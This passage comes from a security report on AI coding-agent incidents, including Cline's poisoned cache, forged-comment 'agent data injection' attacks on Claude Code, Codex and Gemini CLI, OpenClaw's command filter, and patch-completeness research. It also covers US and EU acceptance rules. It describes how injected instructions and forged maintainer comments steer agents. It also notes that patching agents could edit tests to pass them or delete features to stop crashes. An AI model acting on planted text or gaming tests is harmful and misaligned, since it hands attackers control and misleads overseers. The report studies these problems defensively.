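| Audit past releases | By 11 February, then again up to 17 February | Every published version matches the source code and an authorised release |
| Tell users | 17 February | The notice gives the affected versions and the steps for cleaning up |
| Prevent recurrence | Partly done when Cline published its post-mortem | The new controls work, and someone answers security reports |

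A team has to deal with a poisoned cache before it replaces stolen credentials, because an attacker can steal the new tokens too if the release job still uses the poisoned files. Cline stopped using the cache in every workflow that handles publishing credentials. Its post-mortem does not mention deleting the files already in the cache, which other workflows could still have used.

The list of exposed credentials should also include the triage job's own secrets. Khan points out that an attacker could have taken the Anthropic key through which Cline paid for the agent's use of Claude. Cline told him on 10 February that it had replaced the credentials for its bot and model provider as well as the publishing tokens.

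Cline's first audit of its releases stopped at 9 February, the day Cline thought it had revoked the tokens. For npm, Cline checked that authorised accounts had published every version and that the contents matched the source code. The unauthorised release would have passed the account check because it came from one of Cline's own accounts, but comparing its contents with the source code would have exposed it. In the second audit, Cline compared the npm packages with the source code file by file. It also traced the releases on the VS Code, OpenVSX and JetBrains marketplaces to authorised workflow runs.

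The unauthorised release differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw. Updating Cline doesn't remove OpenClaw, so Cline tells users to do both in a notice reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). The entry lists the severity as low. Likhith counted about 4,000 downloads, though some may have come from automated systems. Snyk, unlike Cline, also recommends replacing any credentials on an affected machine. That is sensible for a build server that holds cloud keys, even though nobody has found malicious code in the release.

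To prevent a repeat, Cline replaced its long-lived npm tokens with trusted publishing, in which the release workflow proves its identity to npm and receives a short-lived credential. npm also records which workflow and source commit produced the package. Likhith, who works for a company that sells release monitoring, says all of Cline's earlier legitimate releases already used this method. In its message of 11 February, Cline instead attributes the earlier npm releases to its organisation's accounts. Even if Likhith is right, trusted publishing did not protect Cline while npm still accepted the old token.

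Trusted publishing would not make the shared cache safe either. Poisoned code in the genuine release job could alter the package before publication, and the record would still point to the correct workflow and commit. GitHub (2026) describes an optional npm feature that addresses this more directly by holding each new version until a person approves it with a second login factor, though the approver would still need to examine the package.

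Likhith's company flagged the unauthorised release 14 minutes after it appeared, because the release lacked the usual record of origin. Cline published its correction more than seven and a half hours later. Alerting Cline's staff to any release made outside the normal workflow could have shortened that delay. Cline was still setting up a formal process for receiving vulnerability reports when it published its post-mortem. That change is the most relevant to the 39 days it lost.

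### What a scan of the workflow files could have found

A scanner could have found a warning sign in each of the two workflow files. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a static analyser that traces text from issues and comments into agents' prompts. It also checks who can start the agent, and does not count an allowlist as protection if it admits everyone, as Cline's did.

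The researchers ran it on 13,392 workflows that use AI. It reported 519 possible vulnerabilities, and they confirmed 496 as exploitable, 343 of them previously unknown. They counted a vulnerability as exploitable if an outsider could influence an agent with tools or a later step that relied on a model's output, even if the outsider could not publish a release. The study excludes cache poisoning. The paper appeared three months after the incident, but Cline would not have needed such an advanced tool. A simple rule could have flagged any workflow that admitted every user and gave the agent a shell.

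The nightly release file needed a different check. zizmor's *Audit Rules* documents a scanner for workflow files with a rule against using cached files in release workflows, as Cline's nightly job did. The rule might still have missed that job, which ran on a schedule, because its description mentions releases and code pushes as the usual triggers. Two of zizmor's other rules would probably not have flagged the triage file. One looks for excessive permissions, which Cline had already restricted. The other looks for dangerous triggers but covers only two events, neither of which is the opening of an issue.

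OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* recommends using both CodeQL and zizmor on workflow files. Even with good findings in both files, a reviewer would have needed to know about the shared cache to see that they formed one attack. The files also could not answer several other questions:

- Would the model follow a planted instruction? Trail of Bits, a security company, publishes guidance on reviewing agent workflows that leaves this kind of live testing out of its scope.
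- Could the nightly token publish production releases? The workflow file contains the token's name, but the registry decides what it can do.
- Had somebody already stolen the token?
- Did the stolen token still work after Cline tried to revoke it?

By 10 February, Cline had removed both the triage agent and the publishing workflows' cache, so a scan that day would have found neither. The stolen token continued to work for another week.

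### Why an author's name is not a trust boundary

Cline's prompt included the name of the person who opened the issue. A team that wanted to keep such an agent might tell it to act only on requests from maintainers. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains why this would not be safe.

When an agent reads a discussion on GitHub, it receives each comment with its author's name and role. GitHub supplies the name and role, so they are accurate, but the commenter controls the text. In the model's context, only punctuation and labels separate one comment from the next. By imitating that layout inside a comment, a stranger can make the model mistake part of it for a separate comment by a maintainer. The researchers call this agent data injection. A conventional program would still read the forged part as ordinary text. The imitation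 can mislead the model even when it uses the wrong punctuation, which makes the attack hard to filter.

The agent in this attack still follows its user's instructions. If the user tells it to apply the maintainer's fix, it applies the one that seems to come from the maintainer. The attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. All three asked for approval before running a command, but justified it as a maintainer's suggestion. A user who relied on that explanation would probably approve.

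Choi and colleagues also compared defences, using an agent running GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Ordinary injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time without added defences, while forged data succeeded about half the time.

| Defence | Forged data succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random labels that an attacker cannot predict | 28.7% | 83.3% |
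| Rules about which tool calls the agent may make | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where all data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

Newer models may resist these attacks better, but the results suggest that a model that resists injected instructions can still be fooled by forged data. Only strict tracking stopped every attack, and with it the agent failed most of its ordinary tasks.

For a triage agent, the team can check identity outside the model. Before the agent starts, ordinary code can look up on GitHub who opened the issue and whether that person has permission to change the repository. The code must use the field that identifies the creator. zizmor flags workflows that instead check who last acted on a pull request, because an attacker can exploit the difference.

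This check establishes who started the agent but does not make everything the agent reads trustworthy. For example, a maintainer may ask the agent to summarise an issue with forty comments from strangers. The agent should therefore have only tools the team would be willing to let a stranger use, such as reading public issues and choosing labels from a fixed list. Cline reached a similar conclusion after the incident and said any future automation of this kind would be read-only and have no shell access.

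## Testing whether a code fix is complete

Cline's stolen npm token stayed active because Cline checked a management page instead of the token. Teams can make a similar mistake with code when they block only the attack in the report and close the finding. An attacker can then exploit the same weakness with a slightly different input. OpenClaw's command filter had this problem repeatedly.

### One assumption behind many vulnerabilities

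OpenClaw's command filter reads the text of a command to work out which program it would start, then checks that program against a list of approved programs. Of 470 advisories, 77 concern this filter. Suwansathit and colleagues trace this concentration to a single assumption, that the text of a command is enough to identify it.

The premise fails because the shell and the program both interpret the text after the filter has read it:

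- The shell can join several lines into one command, so it may disagree with the filter about where a command ends.
- Some programs contain many others, so approving one name can approve them all.
- Many programs accept shortened option names, which a filter looking for the full name will miss.
- Environment variables can change what an approved program does.

These problems are independent, so if a developer changes the filter to join lines the way the shell does, the filter will still miss a shortened option.

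A more durable fix would stop relying on the command's text. The harness could run one specific executable without a shell and accept only arguments in a fixed format, while the operating system limits what that program can access. How the filter parses the command would then matter much less.

### Permissions outside the conversation

CapScope, the harness mechanism introduced earlier, bases each agent's permissions on what the task needs instead of a list of dangerous commands, and keeps those permissions outside the model's context. In the forged signing-key attack, the agent that reads the false notice can't edit the key file because it has no write permission.

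Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements, running each 75 times with Qwen3.5-Flash. They planted the same kind of hostile request in a README, the project's instruction file for agents, a skill, a source comment and the test output. An attack counted as successful if it left a marker on the disk.

| Arrangement | Attack succeeded | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
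| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| Permissions for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference because the attacks used ordinary operations, such as writing to a project file. Shared permissions helped more, but the agent that read the hostile text still had the write access another agent needed for the repair. All three attacks that succeeded against CapScope came through the project's instruction file.

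Runs with CapScope took more than twice as long on average as runs with no restrictions, although five runs that hit the 15-minute limit raised the average (the median was 208 seconds). The model often repeated its request after a refusal. It proposed the planted action in 34 CapScope runs, and more than once in 27 of them. In an interactive session, a person could end this by rejecting the first request, but the researchers did not test that.

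CapScope also failed to complete seven repairs. In two, it had not granted a write permission the repair needed. In another two, the agent that ran the tests found the right edit, but the workflow never sent it to an agent that could make it. The last three passed their tests but ran out of time.

CapScope still relies partly on reading command text. It splits a compound command into parts, checks each part and rejects any command that contains another command's output. A mistake in the code that does this could cause the same kind of vulnerability as in OpenClaw's filter. CapScope's protection is strongest for the file-editing tools, where the harness checks the file's actual location.

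### Six tests of a fix

A team can test a fix in six ways, roughly in order of difficulty.

| Test | What a pass shows | How a bad fix can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner no longer reports the flaw | The code no longer matches the scanner's rule | The rewrite hides the flaw from the scanner |
| The original proof of concept fails | The reported attack no longer works | The fix blocks only that input |
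| Existing tests pass | The behaviour they cover still works | They don't cover the code that changed |
| Variants of the attack fail | The variants that the team tried no longer work | The team did not think of the one that works |
| Legitimate inputs still work | The fix preserves the valid uses that the team tried | It breaks a use that nobody tried |
| The root cause is gone | A reviewer found the original mistake and saw that the fix corrects it | The reviewer misunderstood the mistake |

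A good fix can also make existing tests fail. When OpenClaw's developers stopped it from accepting Telegram senders by username, they reversed the expected result of the test that had confirmed the old behaviour.

That fix would have locked out legitimate users whom owners had listed by username. OpenClaw therefore added a repair command that looks up each username and replaces it with the account's permanent number. An owner should check the results, because a username may have passed to someone else since the owner approved it.

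Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2PATCH*, describe a fix that stopped the reported attack but not a close variant. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives into a folder that the user chooses. A malicious archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`, which the library would write outside that folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that the full path of each file began with the path of the chosen folder. In 2025 they changed it to require a path separator after the folder's name. If the chosen folder is `/tmp/x/target`, the two checks give these results:

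| File in the archive | Where it would go | 2016 check | 2025 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt` | `/tmp/x/target/notes.txt` | Accepts | Accepts |
| `../escape.txt` | `/tmp/x/escape.txt` | Rejects | Rejects |
| `../target_EVIL/f` | `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` | Accepts | Rejects |

If a scanner treats any comparison with the chosen folder as adequate protection, and the existing tests unpack only ordinary archives, the 2016 fix would pass the first three tests in the list. It would fail the variant test because the path of the neighbouring folder `target_EVIL` also begins with `/tmp/x/target`. The Semgrep wrapper's path check had the same flaw.

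### Attacking each new patch

Iranmanesh and colleagues built P2Patch to look for such variants automatically. It uses one agent to attack the program and another to repair it:

1. The attacking agent receives a description of the vulnerability and writes a working exploit.
2. The repairing agent changes the program until that exploit fails.
3. The attacking agent looks for a different exploit of the same vulnerability in the repaired program.
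4. If it finds one, the repairing agent must block that too. The process allows up to four rounds of new attacks.

Ordinary software runs each exploit and records it as successful, blocked or inconclusive, so neither agent judges its own work. Timeouts and failed builds count as inconclusive. The software prevents the repairing agent from editing the exploits and the attacking agent from weakening the program. A team that uses an agent to write patches should protect its tests in the same way, because the agent could otherwise change the tests to pass them.

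The researchers tested P2Patch on 101 known vulnerabilities, 60 in Java and 41 in C or C++. In 41 of the 101 runs (41%), the attacking agent found at least one more working exploit after the patch had blocked the original one, for a total of 68 further exploits. The software checked that each exploit worked but not that it differed meaningfully from earlier ones, so the share of runs with a distinct attack may be lower. Three other models found further exploits in 31% to 47% of runs.

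The researchers compared P2Patch with the same coding agent working from the description alone, without an exploit or any later attacks. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5. A patch that blocks every exploit used to build it could still miss others, so the researchers also wrote exploits that neither agent saw.

| Hidden exploits | Vulnerabilities | Exploits | Blocked by single-pass repair | Blocked by P2Patch |
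|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that the official fix blocks | 101 | 324 | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Those that still work after the official fix | 40 | 66 | 42.1% | 62.5% |

Each percentage is an average across vulnerabilities. A patch that blocked three of the four hidden exploits for a vulnerability scored 75%, and a run with no acceptable patch scored zero. P2Patch blocked all the exploits in the first row for 76 of the 101 vulnerabilities, compared with 65 for the single-pass repair. It cost an average of $2.09 per vulnerability, up from $0.45 for the single-pass repair, which is still cheap compared with an engineer's time.

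Most of the improvement came from the repeated attacks. Giving the repairing agent one working exploit had no statistically clear benefit, and in one case it did harm because the exploit led the agent to repair a single path, while the single-pass repair covered more paths. A proof of concept can therefore narrow a developer's attention as well as confirm a flaw.

The second row concerns the projects' own fixes. The researchers found exploits that still worked after the official fix for 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities. They selected these cases by hand, so some maintainers might disagree about whether one belongs to the original vulnerability. But the projects later closed 14 of the gaps themselves, in one case nine and a half years after the first fix.

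### Patches in the wrong place

An incomplete fix often changes the code where the damage appeared instead of the code where the mistake was made. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a compact implementation of the Ruby programming language. In mruby, a compiler translates the user's program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine then runs.

The compiler should pack a function call's arguments into an array when there are 15 or more. In one unusual kind of call, it compared the argument count with the wrong number and left 15 arguments unpacked. Because there were 15, the virtual machine treated an ordinary value as the address of an array. The program then read memory it should not have, and the crash report placed the failure in the virtual machine, although the error was in the compiler.

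The developers corrected the number in the compiler, while a coding agent added a check in the virtual machine that the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but other routines in the virtual machine could still crash in the same way. If the first argument was an array, the program passed the new check and silently used that array's contents as the full list of arguments.

Shen and colleagues looked for this pattern in SEC-bench, an existing set of 300 repair tasks in C and C++. They used Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, which stopped the original crash in 97.3% of tasks. The agent changed a function on the crash stack, the list of functions active when the program crashed, in 81% of its patches. That is often the right place, and the developers also changed such a function in most of the tasks. But in the 92 tasks where the developers' fix was elsewhere, 64% of the agent's patches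 still changed a function on the crash stack.

The researchers then built PatchBench, a harder set of 213 tasks in which the correct fix is always outside the crash stack. They moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the code and rewrote the surrounding lines, because agents may remember published fixes. On SEC-bench, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own.

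To test a patch, they used fuzzing, which automatically generates many altered inputs and runs the program on each one. Inputs that crashed the vulnerable program became variants of the attack, and harmless ones became tests of normal behaviour. A patch had to stop every crash, give the same output as a correct reference version on the harmless inputs, and pass the project's tests. The table shows four of the 11 agents they tested.

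| Agent and model | Original crash stopped | Variants also stopped | Normal behaviour preserved | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

On average, the 11 agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of the 213 tasks but passed every check in only 45.3%, so a benchmark that relied only on the original proof of concept would have overstated their success by a factor of 1.83. It would also have ranked GPT-5 well above Gemini 3.5 Flash, even though Gemini solved slightly more tasks. The low success rates partly reflect the choice of difficult tasks, so they don't mean that about half of all agent-written patches are bad.

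Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed another test, and 41 of them added only a check near the crash. Some agents stopped a crash by removing a feature. One deleted the code that extracts details of encrypted connections in nDPI, a network traffic analyser. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's success rate by only about two percentage points.

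When the researchers reviewed the Codex patches that had passed all of these tests, they found that 7.1% still left part of the root cause in place. A team fixing a new vulnerability also has no correct reference version to compare the patched program with. It can compare the patched program with the vulnerable one on harmless inputs, but it must then decide which differences the fix was supposed to make.

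### The 77 incorrect ContraFix patches

In *CONTRAFIX*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had people check patches that had already passed automated tests. Their repair system, ContraFix, alters the original exploit until it has one input that triggers the flaw and a similar one that does not. It then compares the program's internal values in the two runs. In one mruby vulnerability, a call with 62 arguments was safe and one with 63 overflowed the available memory. From this, the repairing agent learned where the limit was.

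ContraFix accepted a patch for a SEC-bench vulnerability if the program built, the original exploit and its variants failed, and the benchmark's regression tests passed. With GPT-5-mini, it produced accepted patches for 184 of 200 vulnerabilities. Two software engineering researchers then independently examined all 184 patches, along with patches from a rival system, without knowing which system had written each one. They initially agreed on 84.8% of all the patches they examined and settled the rest by discussion.

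| Judgment | ContraFix patches | Share of the 184 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 107 | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, or specific to the exploit | 44 | 23.9% |
| Harmful to valid behaviour | 33 | 17.9% |

Of the 184 ContraFix patches that passed the automated tests, 77 (41.8%) were incorrect. If the 16 vulnerabilities without an accepted patch count as failures, ContraFix correctly repaired 53.5% of the 200 vulnerabilities.

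An incomplete patch for gpac, a multimedia program, added a check to the function that the exploit had used, but neighbouring functions changed the same data and needed the same check. Variants of the original exploit may never reach those functions, so testing more variants might not have exposed the problem. A reviewer could have found the missing checks by searching for all the code that changes that data.

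One patch for the image library OpenJPEG required three values in a file's header to be on one line. This blocked the malicious file, but it also made the program reject valid images, because the format allows the values to be on separate lines. The rival system, Agenticrepair with GPT-5.2, damaged valid behaviour more often, in 81 of its 150 accepted patches. A team that tested only with attacks would have approved many of these patches, because a program that rejects too many files also rejects the exploit.

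### Judging the root cause

In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) compared automated tests with human judgment. They ran Codex and their own repair agent, Kumushi, both using GPT-5.2, on 178 vulnerabilities in C and C++. The tests included 12 hours of fuzzing for each vulnerability to find variants. Kumushi passed in 85.4% of cases and Codex in 86.0%, so the tests showed almost no difference between the two agents.

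Reviewers with security research experience then examined the patches that had passed, without knowing which agent had written them. They judged that 129 of Kumushi's 152 patches (84.9%) fixed the root cause, compared with 119 of Codex's 153 (77.8%), a difference that is not statistically significant by itself. But in 144 cases where both agents had a patch to compare, the reviewers preferred Kumushi's in 68 and Codex's in 39, and rated the others equal. This preference for Kumushi's patches is unlikely to be due to chance.

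Roughly one in five patches by both Kumushi and Codex fixed only the symptom, even though they had passed 12 hours of fuzzing. For a security review, this matters more than the average cost per vulnerability, which was $4.02 for Kumushi and $0.86 for Codex.

Human developers also write incomplete fixes. In *SoK*, Bai, She and colleagues (2026) examined 6,946 fixed bugs in the Linux kernel and found that at least 4.1% of the fixes repaired an earlier fix in the same collection. For 10.3% of the bugs, the fix was outside the directory where the crash occurred. Developers took a median of 55 days to fix these bugs, compared with 33 for the rest.

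A reviewer can make the judgment about root cause easier to check by writing down the mistaken assumption and listing every place in the code that depends on it. For OpenClaw's filter, the assumption is that a command's text identifies what will run. A patch that blocks one more spelling of a command leaves that assumption in place, so the team should keep the finding open or record it as mitigated.

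### Reverting the patch

An exploit can stop working for reasons unrelated to the patch. The test server may have crashed, or a library that the exploit needs may have changed. To address this, the system in *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) applies the patch and runs the exploit, which must fail. It then removes the patch and runs the same exploit again, which must succeed.

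If both results are as expected, the patch very probably caused the change, but the test doesn't show that the patch is complete. The 2016 fix in plexus-utils would pass because `../escape.txt` fails with the check and works without it, but the test doesn't cover paths into the neighbouring folder.

Wu and colleagues also say that the test prevents a broken build from counting as a fix, but this is true only if the build was already broken before the patch. If the patch itself breaks the build, the exploit will fail with the patch and succeed without it, as it would with a good fix. A team should therefore confirm that the patched program builds and handles an ordinary request before running the exploit. P2Patch avoids the problem by treating a failed build as inconclusive.

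The team should run the exploit only on an isolated copy with dummy credentials, because they deliberately restore the vulnerability for half of the test. If the real system was exposed, replacing its credentials is a separate task, as it was at Cline.

### How far these results apply to agent tools

The percentages from C, C++ and Java are a poor guide to how many fixes in agent tools are incomplete. PatchBench, Kumushi and the ContraFix audit all used C and C++ programs, where many vulnerabilities are memory errors. These errors often crash the program or trigger an automatic detector, so fuzzing can identify a successful attack. The flaws in OpenClaw and the MCP servers were mostly in TypeScript, JavaScript or Python, and usually involved commands, file paths or permissions. A program with such a flaw may appear to run normally while it carries out an attacker's command, and there is no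 crash stack to mislead the person fixing it.

The Java results from P2Patch are closer, because they include flaws that allow writing outside a permitted folder. ContraFix also repaired 166 of 225 vulnerabilities in Go, Python and JavaScript according to automated tests, but the researchers did not audit those patches for correctness as they had in C and C++. They inspected the 59 failures and judged 26 of the patches consistent with the developers' fixes. Ten of those 26 had failed because old tests still required the vulnerable behaviour, as OpenClaw's Telegram test did.

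Several of these experiments used small or older models, and the strongest models now available may write better patches. But that would not make the original proof of concept a more reliable test of whether a fix is complete, and the official fixes that P2Patch examined also had gaps.

Before a team can test variants of an attack on an agent tool, it has to define what a successful attack looks like. Bouras and colleagues checked for a marker on the disk. A team testing OpenClaw's filter could install a harmless program that is not on the approved list and writes a marker whenever it runs, then send the filter many differently written commands that try to start the program. Any marker would count as a failure. Commands that use approved programs normally should still work.

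This tests what the computer does rather than how the filter classifies the text, so it would catch cases where the filter and the shell interpret a command differently. As in the earlier retests, the team should send the commands directly to the harness, not through the model. It should also repeat the test on each operating system that OpenClaw supports, since shells and programs differ between them.

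## Formal acceptance under US federal and EU rules

A team can rarely prove that a fix is complete, and it often wants to use or release a tool while some defects are still open. Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In US federal agencies, a named official decides and may let a system run with known defects. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will prohibit manufacturers from releasing a product with a vulnerability that they know about and that an attacker could exploit in practice.

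### The US authorising official

Circular A-130, a policy of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires federal agencies to authorise each information system before using it. NIST sets out the procedure in SP 800-37 Revision 2, *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (December 2018).

The decision belongs to the authorising official, a senior government employee who takes responsibility for the risk of running the system. The official can delegate the preparation but not the decision, and a contractor cannot make that decision.

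The official receives three main documents. The security plan describes the system and its protections, and the assessment report records what the assessors tested and what failed. The plan of action and milestones lists the defects the agency still intends to correct, with tasks, resources and dates. For the invented repository agent, an entry might commit the infrastructure team to move the deployment token out of the test environment by 1 March, with a working prototype by 1 February.

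The official can then refuse authorisation or grant it, usually with conditions and an end date. If the official accepts a defect as residual risk, NIST does not require an entry in the plan of action, although the assessment report must still record the defect. An accepted defect may therefore have no due date and nobody assigned to look at it again, as happened with OpenClaw's plain-text tokens. The official can prevent this by making a review date a condition of authorisation.

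### Binding duties and guidance

Control SA-11 in NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, covers testing by developers. An agency that applies SA-11 must require the developer to plan and carry out tests, produce evidence of the results, follow a verifiable flaw remediation process, and correct the flaws found in testing. An authorising official can still accept a system that only partly satisfies the control, including one with some of those flaws uncorrected.

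NIST's standard control sets include SA-11 for systems whose failure would do moderate or high damage. No standard set includes SA-11's optional additions for static analysis and threat modelling, so an agency that wants either must add it. In August 2025 NIST added an optional root cause analysis to SI-2, its control on flaw remediation. Agencies that use agents to write patches have good reason to adopt it.

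NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, SP 800-218, recommends, among other practices, that software producers model threats, review code, find the root cause of each vulnerability and search for the same mistake elsewhere. NIST published version 1.1 in February 2022 and a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025.

| Document | Subject | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-37 | How an agency authorises a system | Federal agencies, through OMB policy |
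| SP 800-53 | Controls, including SA-11 | Federal agencies, for the controls that apply to each system, and suppliers whose contracts include them |
| SP 800-218 | Secure development practices | Nobody by itself, but an agency can write it into a contract |

OMB used to require suppliers across the government to attest that they followed practices from the framework. It withdrew that requirement in January 2026 and left each agency to decide what evidence to demand. Private companies with no federal customers can ignore all three documents, although many use them voluntarily.

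NIST has written little that is specific to agents. SP 800-218A, from July 2024, adds practices for developing AI models, but it does not cover the shell commands and credentials that cause most security problems in a harness. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of overlays, which adapt the SP 800-53 controls to a particular kind of system. One would cover single agents and another groups of agents. The overlays would help a reviewer choose controls, but the authorising official would still have to judge each open defect.

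### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers software and connected hardware products that a manufacturer supplies commercially in the EU. A coding agent that customers download would normally count as such a product. An agent that exists only as a website is mostly outside the Act, as is open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

The manufacturer must first assess the product's cybersecurity risks, taking into account its intended purpose, foreseeable uses and operating conditions. A threat model can supply much of this assessment. The manufacturer uses the assessment to determine how the Act's technical requirements apply, and must keep it up to date while supporting the product.

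One of those requirements, set out in the European Parliament and Council's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, is that products must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", where applicable and on the basis of the risk assessment. Sorena AI, a compliance company, explains in its guide to this rule that a product does not have to be free from all vulnerabilities.

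The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use "under practical operational conditions", but it does not define "known". A vulnerability recorded in the manufacturer's own tracker with a working proof of concept would be known on any sensible reading. A raw scanner finding is different, because nobody has yet established that an attacker could use it. Leaving scanner reports unread would still be risky for a manufacturer, because the Act also requires regular security tests.

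The European Commission published a draft of its guidance on 3 March 2026 (Linklaters, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026) and the final version on 27 July. The final guidance is not binding, and the risk consultancy Thomas Murray (2026) points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can rule definitively. The consultancy lists four contested questions that the guidance addresses, including open-source software and changes to a product after release. The meaning of "known exploitable" is not among them, so a manufacturer should record its own reasoning in doubtful cases.

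Before selling the product, the manufacturer must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks the product against the Act's requirements. For most products the manufacturer can do this itself. It compiles technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. Some products, such as firewalls, need an outside assessor. Coding agents are not on the list of such products, so most of their manufacturers will probably assess their own products.

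The EU therefore has a stricter rule about defects than US agencies do, but a weaker check before release, because no official has to approve an ordinary product first. National authorities can later investigate a product, order it off the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The duties start at different times.

| Date | What begins to apply |
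|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that carry out outside assessments |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting of actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties, including the rule on known exploitable vulnerabilities |

In September 2026, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) still gave the last two dates. Until December 2027, a manufacturer can therefore release an agent with a known exploitable vulnerability without breaking this rule, but must report any attack that uses it. The reporting duty also covers products that were already on the market.

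A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of such an attack, followed by a fuller notification (TechInformed, 2026). The Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment has established the facts with a reasonable degree of certainty. The EU's reporting platform does not yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Act. The manufacturer therefore has to keep its own evidence of the time.

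### One finding under four dispositions

CVE-2026-35020 is a command injection vulnerability in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It is rated high severity in the record reproduced by GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database. Claude Code inserted the value of the `TERMINAL` environment variable into a shell command that looked up a program. An attacker who could set the variable could add a second command, which ran with the user's privileges.

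Suppose an invented coding agent has the same kind of flaw:

```python
terminal = os.environ["TERMINAL"]
subprocess.run("command -v " + terminal, shell=True)
```

The second line is meant to print the location of a terminal program such as `xterm`, but a value of `xterm; whoami` would also run `whoami`. This agent loads environment variables from a settings file in each project folder, so a stranger who contributes to a project can set the value. The scanner reports the second line as a high-severity finding shortly before release. A US agency wants to use the agent, and the manufacturer wants to sell it in the EU after December 2027.

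| Disposition | Main evidence | US authorising official | EU manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and retested | The change, the tests and a hash of the repaired build | Can accept | Can release |
| False positive | Proof that no attacker can control the value | Can accept | Can release |
| Mitigated but present | A test of the protection in the conditions where people will use the agent | Can accept for that environment | Can release only if the protection makes the flaw unexploitable for ordinary customers |
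| Unfixed with a deadline | A plan with an owner, a date and temporary limits | Can accept with conditions, or refuse | Cannot release if the flaw is exploitable |

**Fixed and retested.** The developer could replace the second line with a function that looks up a program without using a shell. That would stop the second command, but if the agent later starts whatever program the variable names, a stranger could still add a malicious program to the project and put its path in the variable. The developer should therefore also restrict the variable to a fixed list of terminal programs.

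The retest should cover both attacks and an ordinary `xterm`. In the US, the assessors retest the repaired control and record the result, and the finding then needs no entry in the plan of action. In the EU, the manufacturer keeps the results with its technical documentation and can sign the declaration if the rest of the product complies.

The finding would be a false positive if the code replaced the variable with one of three fixed names before the second line. The evidence would be the line that does this and a test showing that a hostile project setting has no effect. A note that "the value comes from configuration" would not be enough, because strangers can write this configuration.

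The US official can rely on the assessors' judgment, but the EU manufacturer usually makes the judgment itself and has a commercial reason to call a finding a false positive rather than delay a release. The manufacturer would do well to have someone outside the product team close the finding. If a researcher later demonstrates the attack, the notes of whoever closed the finding will help show whether the mistake was reasonable.

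The agency might mitigate the vulnerability without removing it by running the agent in an isolated container with no credentials or internet connection. The stranger's command would still run, but it could damage little beyond the project files in the container. The official can accept the remaining risk because the authorisation covers one system in one environment, and the assessors can test the container that the agency will use.

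The manufacturer cannot assume that its customers will build the same container. Many will install the agent directly on a laptop, where the attack works, and the manufacturer must consider such foreseeable use. A built-in protection that is on by default would better support the argument that the flaw is not exploitable. For example, if the agent refused to load `TERMINAL` from any project file, the faulty line would remain but an attacker could no longer reach it. An optional protection such as OpenClaw's sandbox, which is off by default, would leave the flaw exploitable for most users.

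The US official has the most discretion when a defect is unfixed but has a deadline. The plan of action might require a fix within 30 days and restrict the agent to projects written by the agency's own staff until then. The official should refuse if the agent must read outsiders' projects and can reach important credentials, because a deadline doesn't prevent an attack before the fix. If the deadline passes without a fix, somebody must bring the decision back to the official. Otherwise the agency can keep postponing the fix indefinitely.

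The EU manufacturer could not release the agent with only a plan to fix the flaw, because the flaw is known and the proof of concept shows that a stranger can exploit it. The words "where applicable" more naturally excuse a manufacturer from requirements that do not suit its product than from repairs that are inconvenient.

If the manufacturer instead discovers the flaw after release, the Act requires it to remediate the vulnerability without delay, in a way that reflects the risk. The manufacturer may need some days to write and test an update, and customers can keep using the product in the meantime. Sorena AI's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Vulnerability Handling* (2026) adds that the manufacturer must also document vulnerabilities and deal with flaws in components from other suppliers.

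### Fixing everything or accepting some risk

One reason to fix every confirmed vulnerability before release is that the risk from a single defect is hard to judge in isolation. OpenClaw's developers could have defended each of three flaws as tolerable, but together the flaws gave an attacker control of the user's machine. A team that fixes all confirmed flaws does not have to predict how an attacker might combine them.

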